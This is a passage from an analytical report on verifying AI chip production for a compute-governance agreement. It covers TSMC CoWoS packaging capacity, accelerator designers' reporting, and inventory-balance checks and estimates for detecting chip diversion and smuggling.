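packaging wafers = units ÷ (packages per wafer × yield)

To find the number of packages per wafer, Epoch AI lays out the logic dies and HBM stacks, estimates the size of the interposer they need, and calculates how many interposers fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. The table gives rough results from this method for three interposer sizes, with a yield of 98%. The largest interposer has an area of five reticles. A reticle is the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is 858 square millimeters.

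| Interposer | Approximate area | Packages per wafer | Accelerators from 10,000 wafers | Wafers for 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 size | 1,700 mm² | 30 | 294,000 | 34,000 |
| B300 size | 2,900 mm² | 16 | 157,000 | 64,000 |
| Five reticles | 4,300 mm² | 10 | 98,000 | 102,000 |

The same number of wafers can supply three times as many small accelerators as large ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, which would have been enough for 11 million accelerators if every package had been the size of an H100, or 5.9 million if every package had been the size of a B300.

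Wafers track computing power somewhat better. The 157,000 B300s in the table equal about 392,000 H100s in computing power, a third more than the 294,000 H100s that the same wafers could supply. But how well they do so depends on the chip design, and an inspector at the plant doesn't need to estimate because the packages can be counted directly.

Outside analysts have to make their estimates in wafers, and their figures are fairly close. Epoch AI estimates that AMD used 55,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and the bank JP Morgan estimates 52,000. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000. JP Morgan lists its TPU figure under Broadcom, which also designs chips for other customers, so the figure may include wafers used for other chips.

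### TSMC's capacity and plants

CoWoS capacity has grown so fast that forecasts go out of date within months. Epoch AI's sources put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and forecast 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. According to a newer report, 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), equipment suppliers said in July that TSMC had raised its plan for the end of 2026 from 110,000 to more than 130,000. They described the 2027 target of about 200,000 as a low estimate, and optimists expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year.

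Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) gives a growth rate of 80% a year through 2027. At that rate, capacity would grow from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 126,000 a year later and 227,000 at the end of 2027, which fits the newer reports. At 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package about 2 million accelerators of the B300's size every month, or nearly 70,000 a day, so automatic readers would have to scan them.

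TSMC spreads this work over several sites:

| Site | Main packaging work |
|---|---|
| Zhunan | CoWoS, other packaging methods and testing |
| Tainan (AP8) | CoWoS, in a converted display factory |
| Chiayi (AP7) | Mainly SoIC, which stacks dies on top of each other |
| Hsinchu, Taoyuan, Taichung and an older Tainan plant | Various methods, with no published figure for CoWoS |
| Arizona | Two plants, with production planned by 2028 |

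Borecraft expects the Tainan plant alone to pass 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, almost a third of the total. The Zhunan plant covers 14.3 hectares, and when it opened in 2023 its clean room was larger than those of TSMC's other packaging plants combined, according to Taiwan News. TSMC (2023) said it could move capacity there between CoWoS, SoIC and InFO, a packaging method common in phone processors. Inspectors therefore can't work out how many accelerators to expect from the size of the building.

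Because of this flexibility, the same plants also package other products, such as phone and server processors. Inspectors would have to exclude these chips from the count, but they could do so by examining each package.

The list of sites in any agreement would need frequent updates because more packaging plants are coming. Wccftech's *TSMC is now pushing to solve one of the biggest constraints* cites Taiwanese reports that TSMC intends to equip seven plants in Taiwan for advanced packaging and may convert older chip factories. SemiMedia reports that TSMC is considering one or two packaging plants in Arizona beyond the first two.

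### Who else can package accelerators

An agreement that covered only TSMC would soon miss a significant number of chips. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, describes TSMC's CoWoS packaging as sold out through 2027 and Intel's EMIB as the only credible second source. Google's reported order with Intel is for 2028.

EMIB works differently from CoWoS. Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate itself, so the package needs no large interposer and uses no CoWoS wafers. EMIB-T, a newer version, adds vertical connections through the bridges to carry power to the memory and logic above. The evidence that customers will use it has become stronger during 2026:

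- In July, Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*, reported that Google had chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its next TPU, which has the code name Humufish.
- In November, Microsoft became the first company to commit publicly to EMIB, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*.
- On December 4, Intel said it had started making the first batches of a package about 120 millimeters on each side and had validated HBM from all three suppliers for it. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) notes that Intel still has to prove it can assemble such packages in volume.

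On TSMC's October earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was already mass-producing five-reticle packages with very good yields, and that he didn't think any other company could. TSMC is developing nine- and 14-reticle versions. Intel's announcement makes Wei's claim look less secure, but first batches fall far short of millions of units.

ASE and Amkor are more likely to take overflow from TSMC in the near term. They may handle only part of the process for much of this work, such as mounting on substrates, but they gain experience and equipment that they could use to make complete packages. American officials would already know several of their plants from the list of approved OSATs.

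Samsung can make the logic dies, the HBM and the package, but it doesn't appear to have won outside packaging work on the scale of Google's reported order with Intel. If it won such an order, inspectors would again have no other company's records to check Samsung's against.

TSMC is also moving from round wafers to square panels, which waste less space at the edges, in a process called CoPoS. TrendForce, citing Taiwanese press reports, describes a panel of 310 by 310 millimeters that would hold about nine to twelve large packages, compared with four on a wafer. Mass production in Chiayi is due at the end of 2028. Each panel could therefore yield two or three times as many accelerators as a wafer. Inspectors could count packages almost exactly as before, but a count in wafers would need a new conversion.

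### Whether concentration is falling

TSMC still does about 90% of advanced packaging, and its share will probably fall only slowly. The largest known order for a rival is Google's reported order for 3 million of its new TPUs a year. If each TPU would need a five-reticle interposer at TSMC, the order would take about 306,000 CoWoS wafers a year, or 25,500 a month. That is about a tenth of the 260,000 a month that TSMC plans for 2028.

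Other evidence also suggests that concentration will decline slowly. TrendForce expected in September that CoWoS-L would remain the mainstream method for AI chips through 2028, according to I-Connect007. If TSMC's share fell to 80% and Intel reached 10%, the concentration index would drop from 8,100 to about 6,500, still well above the 4,174 that *Artificial Intelligence* gives for HBM.

Higher prices are unlikely to speed this up much. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise in October. Epoch AI uses a price of $17,000 per CoWoS-L wafer, or about $1,060 per B300. A 20% increase would add a little over $200 to a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Designers are looking elsewhere mainly because they can't get enough capacity.

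TSMC may not mind losing some packaging work. When asked about Intel's EMIB-T in July, TSMC's management said packaging capacity was so scarce that competitors would help TSMC sell more wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). An accelerator that Intel packages may still contain TSMC dies, so TSMC's foundry records would include it even if the packaging count didn't.

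The number of companies and sites matters more to inspectors than TSMC's exact share. TSMC's plants, Intel's packaging operations in New Mexico and Malaysia, and the relevant plants of ASE, Amkor and Samsung might add up to a dozen or more sites by 2028, which inspectors could still manage. Designers also have to plan a package around a particular method long before production, and Google reportedly placed its order at least a year and a half ahead, so inspectors should have time to reach a new plant before it ships many accelerators.

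### Building or hiding a packaging line

Packaging lines are easier to build than foundries. The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits on a leading-edge die, so a plant doesn't need EUV scanners. SemiMedia says packaging plants generally take less time to build than wafer plants, and a company can also convert an existing building. TSMC bought the Tainan display factory in 2024, and TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) said small-scale production would start there by the end of 2025.

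Packaging also costs less than chipmaking. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. According to StatementDog's summary, 70% to 80% of this, or at least $42 billion, is for advanced chipmaking, and 10% to 20%, or at most $13 billion, is for packaging, testing, masks and similar items.

Large packaging plants would be hard to hide. TSMC's site in Chiayi is turning sugarcane fields beside a town of around 40,000 people into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026). But a cheater wouldn't need anything so large. To package 100,000 B300s in a year at a 98% yield:

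100,000 ÷ (16 × 0.98) ≈ 6,400 wafers

This is about 530 wafers a month, or 0.4% of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026. A line that size might fit in part of an ordinary electronics factory, and its output would equal 250,000 H100s.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that secret foundries can't make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex. That seems right, but the argument doesn't apply to packaging. A secret packaging line would have trouble with yield, since few engineers have run CoWoS or a similar process. At an 80% yield, it would have to start 125,000 packages to finish 100,000, and the failed packages would destroy 50,000 logic dies and 200,000 HBM stacks. That would be expensive but not impossible for a government.

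Those 125,000 packages would need 250,000 large logic dies and a million HBM stacks. Very few companies make either, so inspectors would be more likely to notice a million missing stacks than to find the building where they were being used.

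## Reports from accelerator designers and cloud companies

A packaging plant's shipping records often end at a test house or a server factory, so inspectors can't reliably establish from them where accelerators went. They also need information from the designer that ordered the chips. The designer decides which parts of each die to switch on, so it knows the final model and its intended speed. Its sales staff know who is buying the chips and often where to deliver them.

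### Where designers lose track

Designers cannot track many chips after the first sale. Epoch AI cites an estimate from 2023 that 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue came from servers it had packaged itself. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the others, so the address on Nvidia's invoice may be a server factory. The server maker knows the next buyer, but if that buyer resells the server, neither company will necessarily find out.

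Google, by contrast, presumably sent all its TPUs to its own data centers until this year, so it could probably name the building each one is in.

The companies that own the chips can fill much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Reports from these five companies would cover most of it. Cloud companies also know who is renting their chips, which a designer often doesn't. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers, so a list of owners would reveal very little about two of the most important users.

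Outsiders have to estimate OpenAI's share of chips from its electricity, while the cloud company running the chips could look up the number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes dividing the megawatts that OpenAI adds in a year among Nvidia's models, according to what Nvidia was selling some months earlier. The result depends heavily on the mix of models, since 100 megawatts could run about 67,000 chips that need 1,500 watts each or 100,000 that need 1,000.

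### Who designs the chips

Voronoi's *Ranked* compares the computing power that five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The shares below are of the five companies' total.

| Designer | Shipments in H100-equivalents | Share | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| Google, with Broadcom | 976,000 | 21.6% | Google, and now Anthropic and others |
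| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | Cloud companies and AI developers |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | Anthropic and Amazon |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | Chinese companies |

Google has probably kept its share since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, and that the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the world total for the quarter would be equivalent to about 9 million H100s, and Google's chips would make up 22% of it. Huawei remains far behind. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

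The designers missing from the table are each small, and Epoch AI thinks chips from all the designers it doesn't track make up less than 10% of the world's stock. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips but disclosed little about them.

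OpenAI could become a much larger chip designer. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* says that Broadcom is shipping more custom chips to OpenAI and Meta. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports that Broadcom expects more than 5 gigawatts of OpenAI chips in its 2028 fiscal year. If each chip drew as much power as a B300 and the rest of the data center doubled the load, 5 gigawatts would power about 1.8 million chips.

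The five shares score about 4,800 on the concentration index used for the other stages. If many small designers held another 10% of the market, the score would be about 3,900, almost the same as for HBM. Inspectors would deal with few large companies, but the number is rising.

### In-house chips and the missing sale

Nvidia's revenue from selling accelerators appears in its accounts. Amazon, however, has Trainium chips made for its own data centers and rents out computing time on them instead of selling them. Outsiders can't easily convert that rental income into a number of chips.

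Google's chips are partly visible because Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue, though that figure combines several customers and includes networking equipment. In 2024 Broadcom's two main customers for custom accelerators were Google and Meta. Epoch AI could subtract Meta's spending of about $987 million because Meta had to disclose it, as Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Analysts will not have a similar disclosure to help them separate out OpenAI's spending.

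Some in-house chips are now going on sale. Michael Parekh's newsletter article *AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will offer them to its cloud customers. These deals will produce invoices that an inspector can check. But they will also put TPUs in other companies' buildings, so Google will gradually stop knowing where all of them are.

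Shared design work makes double counting easy. If an agreement required both Broadcom and Google to report their TPU "production", inspectors might count every chip twice. Epoch AI counts the chips as Google's. For an agreement, it would probably be better for Broadcom to report the finished chips and Google to report only where it installed them, because inspectors can compare Broadcom's orders with TSMC's records.

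### How Epoch AI estimates sales

To estimate how many chips of each model Nvidia sells, Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports from AI computing hardware and subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly based on executives' remarks on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI's method attributes about $126 billion to H100s and H200s, the two main chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, outside China. That would be about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

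In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure meant 3 million accelerators. These figures allow a check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell accelerators. The Blackwell estimate is 15% below Huang's figure, which is good for an estimate from accounts and press reports but leaves nearly half a million accelerators unexplained.

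TPUs are harder to count because Epoch AI has to estimate their price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Its median estimate for Google's Ironwood TPU is $12,000, while one semiconductor research firm estimated $8,000. A billion dollars would buy 83,000 chips at the higher price and 125,000 at the lower. The mix of TPU models adds uncertainty too. In January 2026 Epoch AI decided that Google switches to new TPU models faster than it had assumed. The change raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their total computing power by 36%.

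AMD combines accelerators with server processors in its accounts and only occasionally says how much the accelerators earned. Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates for Huawei, which vary widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 accelerators, while SemiAnalysis put it at 805,000. The official figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, which would explain much of the gap.

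Epoch AI trusts its Nvidia figures most, since they rest on reported revenue, heavy press coverage and Huang's disclosures, and trusts its Amazon figures least. One of its Amazon estimates has since proved too high. In early January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had received about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on satellite images and company statements about two data-center sites, plus a guess at those sites' share of Amazon's total. Epoch AI noted in its data that it was "relatively confident" of a total above 2 million. In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that number in March. The two sites did provide a sound minimum of about a million chips, but the main estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's number.

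Even Amazon's announcement is not a proper count. "Landed" could mean the chips had arrived or were running, and Amazon published the figure about five weeks after the year ended.

Cambricon, a Chinese designer much smaller than Huawei, publishes production and sales counts, which are closer to what inspectors would want. It reported in its annual report that it made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, which implies that about 10,000 went into stock. But the totals include cheap chips for small devices. Epoch AI had to estimate from revenue that these made up about 7,200 of the sales, leaving about 110,000 accelerators.

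### What a mandatory report should contain

In most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. For the last quarter of 2024, its range for one TPU model runs from 118,000 to 242,000 chips. The range for Nvidia's Hopper chips is narrower, from 580,000 to 797,000. Designers have to track their stock to run their businesses, so they could replace these ranges with exact numbers with little extra work.

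A useful report would contain the following fields. Designers would supply the first five, and the companies that own the chips would supply the last.

| Field | Use | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Model, logic dies, memory and measured speed | Converting chips into computing power | Tests on a sample of chips |
| Serial number of each package | Following a chip through later sales | Packaging plant's register |
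| Units finished, shipped, returned, scrapped and in stock | Making the account balance | Final-test records and stock inspections |
| Buyer, and final user if known | Finding who controls the chips | Invoices and the buyer's own report |
| Delivery date and address | Finding where they went | Shipping and customs documents |
| Place of installation and any later move | Confirming that they arrived | Visits to data centers |

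The rules would have to define a unit as one finished package, or a designer could follow Huang and report twice as many units. They should also require figures by calendar month. Nvidia's financial year ends in January and Broadcom's around the start of November, so Epoch AI has to spread their sales across calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate.

Buyers' names would be especially valuable, because companies reveal so little about them. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the big cloud companies' capital spending to divide that half among them. It has even less information about the other half, which includes the smaller buyers that inspectors would probably most want to know about.

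Designers could fairly object that monthly shipment figures by model would reveal a company's results before its investors saw them, and that a competitor could learn a lot from the customer list. The inspectorate would need to keep individual reports secret, stop its staff from trading on them, and publish only combined totals after a delay.

### Existing and proposed duties

The American foundry due diligence rule already collects some of this information, but its quarterly reports leave out approved designers such as Nvidia, so it doesn't produce a complete list of chips and owners.

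The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would come closer. It would require export-controlled AI chips to have some means of verifying their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached a different user or showed signs of tampering. This would solve part of the resale problem, because the designer could learn where a chip was without relying on each successive owner. But the bill covers only exports, and Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. An international count would need the same information about the chips there.

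*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide supply registry. Every manufacturer of high-performance AI chips would register its plants and report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. In regular and surprise audits, inspectors would check the entries against factory logs, customs documents and cloud companies' purchase records. The registry would not itself block sales, but governments could use it to refuse export licenses to companies with suspicious reports.

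Two details of the proposal are less convincing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest defining the chips with benchmarks such as MLPerf, an industry test of how fast hardware runs AI tasks. A measure of peak speed such as TPP would be easier to apply, because benchmark results depend partly on software and a designer could improve a chip's result after registering it. They also suggest recording serial numbers on a blockchain, which would make entries hard to change later but wouldn't help if the original entry was false.

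Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a chain-of-custody database to track chips after the first sale. It would record each chip's serial number, owners, transfers and declared use. Owners would face audits, and customs officers could seize unregistered chips. Cloud companies would have separate "know your customer" duties, modeled on those in banking. They would check the identity of anyone renting computing power above a threshold, record the planned AI project and report suspicious requests.

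Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion in 2024 for systemic failures in such checks, which shows that governments can punish a company severely. But the case also shows that a large, closely regulated bank could neglect these duties, so cloud companies' customer records would need regular audits too.

### Why self-reports need a second source

Designers would have a reason to under-report if an agreement capped their output. Inspectors who checked the reports against financial accounts would catch only crude attempts. Suppose Nvidia sold a million Blackwell chips for $37 billion, or $37,000 each, but told inspectors that it had sold 900,000. The average price would appear to be about $41,100. Epoch AI considers anything from $33,000 to $42,000 plausible for the B200 version, so the false report would look normal.

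Packaging records are a much better check, since the designer would need the packaging plant's help to hide 100,000 accelerators. Buyers' reports are another useful check. If five companies own 71% of the world's computing power and all of them list their chips by serial number, a designer can't hide many sales to them unless they lie as well. This check fails for in-house chips such as Amazon's Trainium, because the designer is also the owner. For Trainiums, inspectors would have to depend on packaging records and visits to Amazon's data centers.

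Listed companies can be sued for misleading investors, but investors would never see a confidential report to inspectors, so an agreement would need its own penalties for false reports. It could also reward whistleblowers, as the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would do for people who report export control violations. Such rewards could work well because many employees at a designer would know the true sales figures.

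New designers are a different problem because inspectors may not know they exist. A company can design chips without owning a factory, and Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes dozens of chip architectures in serious development, though only a few have reached wide use. Most new designers will probably stay small. Even Intel missed a $500 million sales target for its Gaudi accelerators in 2024. But a successful designer can grow quickly. Cambricon sold about 25,000 of its main accelerator in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, and is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026.

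An agreement could handle this by forbidding foundries and packaging plants to accept accelerator orders from unregistered designers. A new company can't avoid those plants, so inspectors would learn about it months before it had anything to sell. Small designers could use a shorter form, but a full exemption would encourage a large company to divide its orders among several small ones. Registration alone wouldn't expose a front company like Sophgo, so inspectors would have to ask a new designer's customers whether they had received the chips.

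## Comparing counts between stages to detect diversion

Designers, foundries and packaging plants can all submit false reports. But each accelerator needs a known number of dies and memory stacks, so inspectors with reports from every stage can check them against each other. Diversion, the movement of chips or parts out of declared channels, should then appear as parts that one company reported shipping and no other company reported using.

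### One balance for every part

For any part, at any site and over any period:

opening stock + received − used − scrapped − closing stock = unexplained difference

If the records are complete and honest, the result is zero. The table applies the equation to one month at an imaginary packaging plant that mounts 100,000 B300s and to a cloud company that buys some of them. In the packages column, "received" means mounted on substrates and "used" means shipped after passing the final test. For the cloud company, "used" means installed.

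| | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Packages | Accelerators at the cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60,000 | 400,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Received | 210,000 | 820,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Used | 200,000 | 800,000 | 97,000 | 38,000 |
| Scrapped | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 67,000 | 418,000 | 16,000 | 6,500 |
| Unexplained difference | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The "received" line should come from the supplier, because a plant that hides parts can leave them out of its own receipts. In this example, the foundry would report that it shipped 210,000 dies, and the packaging plant would have to account for all of them.

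Double counting in the scrap line could also hide diversion. The 2,000 failed packages contained 4,000 good dies, which are already counted under "used". If the plant also listed them as scrapped dies, it could remove 4,000 other dies from the building and the books would still balance.

Nuclear inspectors use the same equation and call the result "material unaccounted for". Their job is harder in one respect, because plutonium moves through a reprocessing plant as a liquid and they must estimate the amount from volumes and concentrations. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Accelerators are separate objects that inspectors can count one by one, as they already do with nuclear fuel assemblies.

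### What a gap would suggest

If dies leave the foundry and no packaging plant mounts them, they may be in storage or at a test house. They may also have gone to an undeclared packaging line or a front company, as when TSMC's dies ended up with Huawei. Whoever has them still needs HBM and a packaging line, so inspectors probably have some time to find out where the dies went.

Missing HBM is harder to interpret, because the same type of stack can fit several accelerators and companies often buy it early. It is more worrying if dies are also missing in the proportion an accelerator uses. For example, 20,000 missing B300 dies and 80,000 missing stacks would be exactly enough for 10,000 accelerators, which would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

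A gap after final test is the most urgent, since the missing units are complete accelerators that someone could be running within weeks. A gap between delivery and installation is the hardest to interpret, because the chips may be waiting for power or the buyer may have resold them.

A plant may also ship more packages than its recorded dies could supply, which means it has an undeclared stock of dies or an undeclared supplier. Inspectors should take this surplus as seriously as a loss, because it may be their only sign of a foundry they don't know about.

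### Small diversions and large totals

Suppose the world makes 10 million accelerators a year and inspectors estimate that number at two stages, with an independent random error of 1% at each. Each estimate has a standard error of 100,000 chips. For the difference between them, the standard error is:

√(100,000² + 100,000²) ≈ 141,000

If inspectors accepted a false alarm one year in twenty, they would investigate only gaps above about 233,000 chips. A diversion of 100,000 B300s would have about a 17% chance of triggering an investigation. The diversion would have to reach about 465,000 chips for inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing it.

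Counting every month helps if the errors are random. Twelve independent monthly comparisons, each with the same 1% error, would reduce the standard error for the year to about 41,000. But many errors repeat. If inspectors assume the wrong yield in January, they will probably do so again in February, and the error will grow with the total.

Serial numbers remove this kind of error. If 60,000 packages never turned up at a data center or a declared storage site, inspectors could identify each one by comparing two lists. Many would be in transit, so inspectors should sort the unmatched numbers by age and ask about the oldest. Nvidia's 700,000 stored H200s show that an honest company can hold chips for months, so owners would have to declare the chips they store as well as those they install.

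False records are a separate problem. A plant can leave a package out of the register, and an owner can keep reporting a chip it has sold. Someone could also copy a valid number onto a second chip, which inspectors would notice only if they combined every owner's list and found the same number twice.

### Aligning the dates

Output is growing so quickly that an ordinary delay can look like a theft. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or 39 weeks. An accelerator enters packaging about eight weeks before its sale, so on any given day the amount entering packaging exceeds the amount sold by:

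2^(8/39) − 1 ≈ 15%

An inspector who compared December's packaging with December's sales would therefore find a large gap even though no chips were missing.

Shifting one set of figures by eight weeks removes most of the gap, but the lag is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at six to ten weeks, which corresponds to a gap of 11% to 19%. If the inspector allowed for eight weeks and the true lag was ten, a false gap of almost 4% would remain. On 10 million accelerators, that is over 350,000 chips, more than twice the standard error in the previous example.

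These figures assume smooth growth, which is unusual for a single product. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and the total computing power shipped doubled. At that pace, an eight-week lag would produce a gap of 36% in chips and 53% in computing power.

Company accounts also add delays. In October 2026 Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recently started shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no Rubin sales in its latest accounts, which ran to July. Nvidia's financial year also ends nearly four weeks after the calendar year, and four weeks of growth at the current rate is about 7%.

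The best solution is to count the chips between stages. Every company would close its ledger on the same day and report its chips in production, storage and transit as closing stock. At 10 million accelerators a year, an eight-week pipeline holds about 1.5 million. Financial accounts are a poor substitute because they value stock in dollars. Nvidia had $8.8 billion each of unfinished and finished products in January 2026, and Epoch AI had to estimate how much of each was for data-center GPUs, which GPU models these were and how far along the unfinished ones were.

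### How well outside estimates agree

Analysts already compare stages, though with estimates instead of company records. Epoch AI built its component data partly to check its chip sales figures, since designers can't have sold more chips than the world's supply of parts allowed.

One check compares Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafer counts with SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI's estimates assume a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer, and the last column shows the average price that would make the two sets agree.

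| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Gap | Price that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI suggests that its fixed price may be the cause, because TSMC's average price changes with its customers and the versions of the process they use. That is plausible, since most of the prices in the table are within or very close to Epoch AI's own range of $17,000 to $22,000. Agreement to within 13% is good for analysts, but the gap for the whole year is about 93,000 wafers, enough for roughly 2 million accelerators with two large dies each, so nobody could use figures like these to look for diversion.

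Packaging estimates show a similar pattern. For 2024, JP Morgan's estimates of CoWoS wafers are about 3% higher than Epoch AI's for Nvidia but 37% higher for Google's TPUs.

The result was better for the H20s that Nvidia couldn't sell because of export rules. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of them. Epoch AI divided this by roughly $3,000, its estimate of what the parts of an H20 cost, and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave. Even in this easy case, with one model, one date and a published dollar amount, the estimate had a range of 100,000 chips.

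Epoch AI's component study also has an unexplained difference, the "other" supply that can't be assigned to the four big American designers. Even if this were zero, it wouldn't prove that the four used everything, because wrong dates can push their estimated use above the supply. Sudden changes are more informative. For example, random error is unlikely to explain the jump in "other" HBM while Chinese companies were stockpiling it.

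### Estimating how many chips smugglers took

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure diversion of accelerators. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which American rules generally allow.

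The study makes two estimates, one from each end of the smuggling route. The diversion estimate starts with a list of chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate channels in 2024 and 2025. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90% of it.

In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly says that servers worth $510 million reached China, though Epoch AI reads other passages as meaning that at least half of the $2.5 billion did.

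Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

This comparison lacks most of the terms in the balance equation. Some of the 50,000 chips might have been in storage, in transit or legitimately resold, so Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from none to all of them. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, values Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and thinks the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Comparing a list of serial numbers from Nvidia's site visits with the import records would narrow the question to particular machines.

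To get from the alleged cases to a total, Epoch AI has to guess how many it missed. A rough version of the calculation takes three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest, which comes to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If 80% of the allegations are accurate, that leaves 153,000. Then:

- if investigators detected 80% of all diversion, the true total is about 190,000
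- if they detected 25%, it is about 610,000
- if they detected 10%, it is about 1.5 million

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The study sets the median rate at about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable but isn't evidence about chips. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the rate, while a footnote puts the upper end at 60%.

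The resale estimate starts with dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (which could be from about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who smuggle chips in themselves. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

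Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. They probably share some errors, because both use a few of the same cases and depend on what journalists found. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. In April 2025, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work and projected a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year. Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from the same researchers. Its total is higher partly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips. Counted in chips rather than H100-equivalents, Epoch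 AI's median is 466,000, close to the figure of over 450,000 that *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites.

About 280,000 of those chips were smuggled in 2025. In the example with 10 million accelerators and a 1% error, the alarm threshold was 233,000 chips, so even smuggling on this scale would barely have exceeded it.

### What customs records add

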